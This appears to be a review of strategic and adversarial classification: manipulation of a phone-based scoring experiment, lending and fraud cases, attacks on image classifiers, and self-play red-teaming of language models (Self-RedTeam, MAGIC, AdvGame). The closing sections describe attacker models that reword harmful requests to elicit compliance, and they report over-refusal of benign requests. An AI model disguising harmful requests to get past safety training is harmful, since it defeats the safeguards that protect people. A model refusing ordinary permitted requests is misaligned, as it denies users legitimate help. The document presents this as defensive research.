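2. In simple weeks, it paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
3. In complex weeks, it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the person had some characteristic, such as a high income.

The simple weeks provided estimates of the cost of manipulation. In the model, changing a behaviour by $d$ actions costs $\tfrac12 c\,d^2$, so someone who earns $\beta$ cents per action makes $\beta/c$ extra actions. The estimate of $c$ was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of one cent per action should produce about 29 more texts a week but two more calls. Participants needed a reward of about six cents to get one more person to text them. Manipulation was at least twice as easy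 for the tenth of participants who were best at it as for the tenth who were worst.

The researchers then trained two kinds of linear rule. One was an ordinary rule fitted to the control weeks. The other anticipated manipulation. For a single behaviour $x$, with $y$ as the payment the person ought to receive, it solves

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y-\alpha-\beta\,(x+\beta/c)\big)^2\Big]$$

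The term $\beta/c$ is the expected manipulation, so the rule puts less weight on behaviours that are easier to change. In the rule for income, the weight fell by almost three-quarters on outgoing texts but by only 13% on outgoing calls.

#### What participants did

In the complex weeks, some participants saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed what they would earn. Among those who saw only the goal, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. With the formula and calculator, 75% went in the rewarded direction. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant, but the pattern fits the noisy-response model better than the exact one.

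The next table shows the typical error in payments, averaged over all the characteristics tested. The first two columns were calculated from the training data, and the last two are results from the complex weeks.

| Rule | No manipulation | Predicted if disclosed | Actual, hidden | Actual, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.66 | $7.78 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Anticipates manipulation | $3.74 | $4.02 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

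Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The rule that anticipated manipulation, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule. These estimates differ between versions of the study. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%. In every version, anticipating manipulation removed more than half of the error added by disclosure.

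The response model correctly predicted which rule would do better, but it predicted that manipulation would add $4.12 to the ordinary rule's error, and the actual increase was only $0.98. One possible reason for the overestimate is that the app capped payments at 1,000 shillings, whereas in the model people can always earn more by doing more.

Three features of the experiment limit how far its results apply. The phone data explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so there was little accuracy to lose. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) also chose characteristics for which the two rules differed, and they acknowledge in an online appendix that this choice may favour cases unusually sensitive to manipulation. Unlike someone who deceives a bank, participants were openly invited to manipulate the app and faced no penalty for doing so.

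#### Can a survey replace the experiment?

Few defenders can pay 1,500 people to manipulate a classifier for months, so Björkegren and colleagues also asked online workers and experts hypothetical questions about manipulation. The answers suggested that seven phone behaviours were almost equally hard to change, with the highest cost only 1.5 times the lowest. In the experiment, the highest cost was about 100 times the lowest.

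A rule for predicting income based on the survey costs had a predicted error of $3.64 under disclosure, compared with $3.88 for an ordinary rule and $3.59 for one based on measured costs. The survey costs therefore gave about four-fifths of the improvement that measured costs did. For predicting intelligence, they gave no improvement. Both results are predictions from the response model, since nobody paid participants according to the survey-based rules.

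### Opponents who act together

The models also treat each input as a separate contest between one person and the classifier. Cooperation adds little if the classifier is public and fixed, because each person can already find their own best response, but it matters more when the classifier is secret. In Germany, a campaign collected people's credit records to reverse-engineer the formula of SCHUFA, the country's main credit-scoring company. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to pose as different borrowers, studied a digital lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. A model in which each applicant learns only from a few friends would badly underestimate how much he could learn.

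Someone other than the person being classified may also manipulate the data, as the New York teachers did. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a Colombian welfare programme in which manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after the government let local officials see how it decided who was eligible. A defender who estimates how hard manipulation is by asking the people being classified will miss helpers who can change a record with a few keystrokes.

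People can affect one another without cooperating. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation system that sends everyone leaving a concert down the same fast road, which then jams. Something similar happens when a lender can fund only half its applicants and accepts the highest scores. One applicant's manipulation can then lose another applicant a loan, which could not happen with a fixed threshold. If everyone raises their score by 0.2, the ranking stays the same and the lender makes no errors, although everyone has wasted their effort. If only a random half do so, the cutoff is 0.6. The lender then accepts manipulators who started between 0.4 and 0.5 and rejects honest applicants between 0.5 and 0.6, for a total error of 0.1.

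### Which mistakes are dangerous

Adversarial training's guarantee covers every change within the attack budget, so an opponent who blunders can do no more damage than a competent one, whereas strategic training is safe against only some blunders.

| The opponent's mistake | Adversarial training | Strategic training |
|---|---|---|
| Misses a change that would have worked | Covered | Covered, unless the classifier relies on people to move |
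| Causes an error it didn't want | Covered | May not be covered |
| Spends more than success is worth | Covered only within the budget | Covered only within the budget |

The first mistake usually helps the defender, because an attacker who gives up after a short search leaves the image classified as it was. The exception is a classifier like the lender's threshold of 0.7, which works only if qualified applicants know they can reach it and then do so. In the examples of noisy responses and hidden thresholds, mistakes by these applicants raised the error.

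The second mistake is the main danger for image classifiers. Suppose an attacker wants a car to classify a "children crossing" sign as a speed limit of 100. The attacker has no access to the car's classifier, so they design the alteration using a similar one. The car's classifier then labels the altered sign "sharp bend". The attacker gains nothing, but the car still passes the school too fast. A defender who trained the classifier only against alterations meant to produce "100" had no reason to protect the boundary between the two warning signs.

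Such accidents should be less common than deliberate attacks on the same boundary, because the attacker isn't searching for them. Ehrenberg and colleagues' strategic training also gives some protection, since their simulated opponents submit failed attacks and the network learns from those images too. But those opponents can see the network. An attacker working from a copy will fail in different ways, and the training doesn't ensure that the network can handle those failures.

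### Populations of honest users, manipulators and saboteurs

A deployed classifier usually meets several kinds of people at once. Most leave their inputs alone, some want a particular answer, and a few may want any error. If their shares are $h$, $m$ and $s$, and the classifier's error rates on their inputs are $e_h$, $e_m$ and $e_s$, the expected harm is

$$h\,e_h+m\,w_m\,e_m+s\,w_s\,e_s$$

where $w_m$ and $w_s$ say how harmful an error on a manipulator's or saboteur's input is, compared with an error on an honest one.

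Ehrenberg and colleagues measured all three error rates for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 in an experiment with two targets per class. The table assumes that 80% of inputs come from honest users, 15% from manipulators with the expected targets and 5% from saboteurs, and that all errors are equally harmful. For ordinary training, it also assumes that every attack succeeds. "Fallback" means that the simulated opponent switched to an any-error attack when it couldn't reach its targets. All figures are error rates in per cent.

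| Training | Honest users | Manipulators | Saboteurs | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9 | 100 | 100 | 25.5 |
| Strategic | 26.3 | 36.9 | 69.6 | 30.1 |
| Strategic with fallback | 17.6 | 37.9 | 56.8 | 22.6 |
| Adversarial | 18.3 | 39.2 | 52.1 | 23.1 |

The total for strategic training with the fallback is $0.80\times17.6+0.15\times37.9+0.05\times56.8=22.6$. This is only half a point better than adversarial training, a difference too small to rely on. Plain strategic training does best against the manipulators it was built for, but it makes so many errors on honest users that it does worst overall.

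The ranking depends on how much harm saboteurs do and how common attacks are. If an error on a saboteur's input is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as any other error, adversarial training becomes the best choice, even though saboteurs send only one input in twenty. If all errors are equally harmful and there are three manipulators for every saboteur, ordinary training is best when attacks make up less than about 16% of inputs.

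This calculation assumes that honest users, manipulators and saboteurs send the same distribution of inputs. If they do, a defender who has trained against an incentive set is also protected against any mixture of the opponents in it. The error under the mixture is an average of the errors each opponent would cause alone, and that average can't exceed the largest of those errors.

However, attackers tend to choose their inputs. In the earlier lending example, with a threshold of 0.5, the unqualified applicants and the rival bank together cause twice the error that either causes alone, because they act on different people. So a defender who expects several kinds of opponent at once should combine their targets in a single utility matrix, even if that amounts to assuming a hostile opponent, as it does for this lender.

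## Separate goals for attacker and defender in language model safety training

Companies train language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and some users reword their requests to get around this. The model therefore has to tell harmful requests from benign ones, much as a classifier does. It can fail by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a benign one.

Several research groups train this model, the defender, against a second model, the attacker, which rewrites requests to cause such failures. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI reports using this kind of training for GPT-5.6. The designers have to choose how to reward the attacker, and they disagree about whether its reward should be the exact opposite of the defender's.

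### Self-RedTeam and its guarantee

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, chose a zero-sum reward. In their method, Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, one model plays both roles:

1. As attacker, the model receives a harmful or benign request and rewrites it without changing its intent. It tries to make harmful requests look innocent and innocent ones look harmful.
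2. As defender, it answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely in each role.

The defender gains $h$ for a harmless answer and loses $h$ for a harmful one. It also gains $r$ for refusing a harmful request or answering a benign one, and loses $r$ for doing the reverse. The attacker's reward is the negative of this total. Smaller rewards for correct formatting and for preserving the request's intent are not zero-sum.

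Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. Let $R(a,d)$ be the defender's reward when the attacker sends prompt $a$ and the defender gives answer $d$. An unsafe answer is worth $-1$, and a safe one is worth at least 0. The objective is

$$\min_{\text{attacker}}\ \max_{\text{defender}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(a,d)\big]$$

By the theorem, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe at a Nash equilibrium. If some prompt reliably produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's reward to $-1$. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

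The guarantee holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't establish. It also requires that a refusal never scores below zero. "Safe" means only that the judge rates the answer as safe. With the rewards used in practice, $h$ must be larger than $r$ so that a harmful answer to a benign request scores below zero.

Liu and colleagues' extension of the theorem to practical training has a further difficulty. They treat the additional goals as limits on what each player may do, including a rule that the defender must not refuse benign requests. The proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, which this rule excludes. The proof still works if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt, but that defender must be able to tell harmful requests from benign ones.

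The theorem also does not cover usefulness. La Malfa and colleagues prove that when only safety counts, refusing every request is an optimal strategy. Self-RedTeam avoids this outcome by including benign requests and penalising the model for refusing them.

Actual training falls well short of the guarantee. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, originally gave harmful answers to 86.4% of the disguised harmful requests in the WildJailbreak collection. Self-RedTeam reduced this to 48.9%, and the model still answered 97.9% of disguised benign requests, down from 99.2%.

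### Safe on average or safe every time

Wen, He and colleagues (2026) object in *MAGIC* that the zero-sum guarantee holds only on average. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next.

For example, suppose the defender's average reward at equilibrium is 0.5. For some prompt that the attacker never sends, the defender would give an excellent answer worth 1 nine times out of ten and an unsafe answer worth $-1$ the rest of the time, for an average reward of 0.8. Because 0.8 is higher than 0.5, the attacker has no reason to send that prompt, and the defender has no reason to improve its answers to a prompt it never receives. The equilibrium therefore holds even though one in ten answers to that prompt would be unsafe.

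Wen and colleagues instead use a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Any answer the defender might give must then receive the highest reward available for that prompt. If a refusal receives a reward of at least 0, all of these answers do too, and they are safe by the judge's standard.

This guarantee is stronger, but it assumes more about the defender. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally infeasible for large language models. Their method, MAGIC, approximates it by training the attacker and defender in turn, each against a frozen copy of the other.

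The proof doesn't use the attacker's reward, so this guarantee doesn't require a zero-sum game. A defender that responds perfectly to every prompt can't improve by training against an attacker. In practice, the attacker's goals matter because they determine which prompts an imperfect defender trains on.

### AdvGame and the problem of gibberish

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum reward gives the defender poor practice because it makes the attacker's task too easy. Their method, AdvGame, was first released in December 2025 and trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The attacker rewrites each request in two ways, the defender answers each version twice, and a judge picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately.

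For harmful requests, the defender should "deflect" by offering safe, related information instead of complying or flatly refusing. For benign requests, it should give a direct and helpful answer. A zero-sum attacker would succeed whenever the defender failed to respond in the right way, so it could win with either kind of request by making the defender produce gibberish.

AdvGame instead swaps the two goals, so the attacker succeeds only when the defender treats a request as the wrong kind:

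| Original request | Defender's goal | AdvGame attacker's goal | Zero-sum attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflection | Compliance | Anything but a good deflection |
| Benign | Compliance | Deflection | Anything but a helpful answer |

Suppose a judge gives each answer to a harmful request two scores from 0 to 10, one for deflection and one for compliance. A good deflection gets 9 and 0, a detailed harmful answer gets 0 and 9, and gibberish gets 0 and 0. A zero-sum attacker receives the negative of the deflection score, so it gets 0 for both gibberish and the harmful answer. AdvGame's attacker receives the compliance score, so it gets 9 for the harmful answer and 0 for gibberish.

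In image-classifier terms, a zero-sum attacker has two target classes for each kind of request, while AdvGame's attacker has one. If deflection and compliance were the only possible answers, the two attackers would have the same goals.

A separate rule disqualifies rewritten requests that change the original meaning. Without it, the attacker could turn a harmful request into a harmless one and be rewarded when the defender answered it.

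#### Does a zero-sum reward always favour gibberish?

The argument applies less strongly to Self-RedTeam than to a zero-sum version of AdvGame. Take $h=2$ and $r=1$, and suppose the judge labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. For a harmful request, Self-RedTeam's attacker then gets 3 for a harmful answer, $-1$ for gibberish and $-3$ for a refusal. For a benign request, it gets $-3$ for gibberish, the lowest possible reward. The attacker therefore has some incentive to provoke gibberish but a much stronger one to provoke harmful answers.

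*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim et al., 2026) avoids the problem while keeping the two rewards opposed on harmful requests. The attacker earns a reward $A$ only if the answer is on topic and either harmful or detailed, so gibberish earns it nothing. The defender gets $1-A$. A separate reward for helpfulness on benign requests discourages the defender from refusing everything. The incentive to elicit gibberish thus comes from a judge that counts every poor answer as a win for the attacker, and a zero-sum game doesn't need such a judge.

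Other researchers reach different conclusions about how the players' rewards should relate. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) keeps a zero-sum reward on the grounds that it stabilises training and prevents both players' rewards from rising together. *The Alignment Waltz* (2025) rewards two models for the same outcome, so that one gives the other feedback instead of attacking it.

### Safety and usefulness

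Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam and with the original models. All figures in the table are percentages. The first four rows show the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, so lower is better. Higher is better in the other rows. MMLU tests general knowledge, and Arena-Hard uses a judge model to compare answers to open-ended requests.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama3.1-8B, original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
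|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| Harmful: WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| Harmful: DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| Harmful: WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Benign answered: WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
| Benign answered: XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
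| MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

AdvGame was safer than Self-RedTeam on seven of the eight safety comparisons and kept general ability close to that of the original models. On Qwen, two attacks that adapt to the model and use readable text succeeded 7.2% and 10.0% of the time against AdvGame, compared with 37.2% and 40.3% against Self-RedTeam. An attack that uses unreadable text, which AdvGame isn't designed to resist, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3%) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4%).

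The results for Llama are less impressive. On DAN, a collection of prompts that people have used against chatbots, AdvGame's failure rate was 42.0%, while three other defences on a closely related model had rates of 1% or less. But one of those three answered only 11.2% of the benign WildJailbreak requests.

AdvGame reduced the share of these benign requests that Llama answered from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to produce the difficult benign requests that would have taught the defender not to refuse them. They point out that Llama had a similar problem when trained with Self-RedTeam, answering 72.8% of them.

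But that figure comes from a version of Self-RedTeam that Paulus and colleagues trained with the public code. Liu and colleagues reported 93.6% for their own Llama model. Different judges may explain some of the gap, but the two groups reported almost the same figures for the original Llama (98.8% and 98.4%), so the comparison on Llama may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. For Qwen, Paulus and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam model, and their 98.4% is close to the 97.9% Liu and colleagues reported.

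### Did the separate goals cause the improvement?

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in several ways, and Paulus and colleagues ran no experiment that changed only the attacker's reward from zero-sum to non-zero-sum. They tested other parts of the method on Qwen, and some made a large difference.

During training, AdvGame generates text with a running average of each model's recent weights, which makes learning more stable. Without this averaging, the failure rate rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak. The rates without averaging are worse than Self-RedTeam's on both benchmarks, even though the attacker still had its separate goal. Scoring answers one at a time instead of in pairs raised the WildJailbreak rate from 8.5% to 30.8%.

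The closest comparison uses a version of AdvGame with numerical scores and a learning algorithm more like Self-RedTeam's. On Qwen, its failure rate was 14.9% on HarmBench, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam, and 22.3% on WildJailbreak, compared with 41.1%. But this version still differs from Self-RedTeam in using two separate models and a different judge, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone.

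MAGIC's results are a reason to suspect that separating the models matters more than separating their goals. MAGIC uses two models, but its safety reward is zero-sum, apart from a formatting reward for the attacker. Wen and colleagues tested MAGIC and Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. MAGIC's failure rate on WildJailbreak was 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for Self-RedTeam, and it answered 96.8% of the benign requests, compared with 98.0% for Self-RedTeam. Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull a shared set of weights in conflicting directions.

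This comparison is also imperfect, because MAGIC's attacker first learns from worked examples of rewritten requests, and the same judge model both trained MAGIC and scored these tests. When a different judge scored two adaptive attacks, MAGIC's lead was smaller, with failure rates of 25.3% and 35.6% against 31.9% and 40.0%. Still, MAGIC shows that a zero-sum reward can produce a much safer model than Self-RedTeam did.

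### How far the parallel goes

Like strategic training, AdvGame replaces an attacker that gains from any failure with one that gains only from particular failures, but it does so for a different reason. Strategic training ignores errors that real opponents are unlikely to want, while AdvGame leaves out gibberish, which is too easy to provoke, so that the attacker has to look for failures the defender can learn more from.

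Paulus and colleagues chose the attacker's goals to improve training rather than estimating them from the behaviour of real attackers. The goals are realistic for harmful requests, because someone who wants dangerous instructions has no use for gibberish, but usually not for benign ones. A person with an innocent question wants an answer and would reword the question to get one, much as a qualified loan applicant raises their score to reach the threshold. AdvGame's attacker instead tries to get the request refused, which only a saboteur would want in real life. The designers gave it this goal to keep the defender from refusing too much.

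The safety tests also measure compliance with harmful requests, the same failure that AdvGame's attacker was trained to cause. Unlike the misspecification tests on image classifiers, they don't include an opponent with a different goal. AdvGame trains its defender to prefer sensible answers to gibberish, but its attacker never searches for prompts that produce gibberish, so the defender might be vulnerable to them. One way to test this would be to train a new attacker to provoke gibberish and use it against both an AdvGame defender and one trained with a zero-sum reward.
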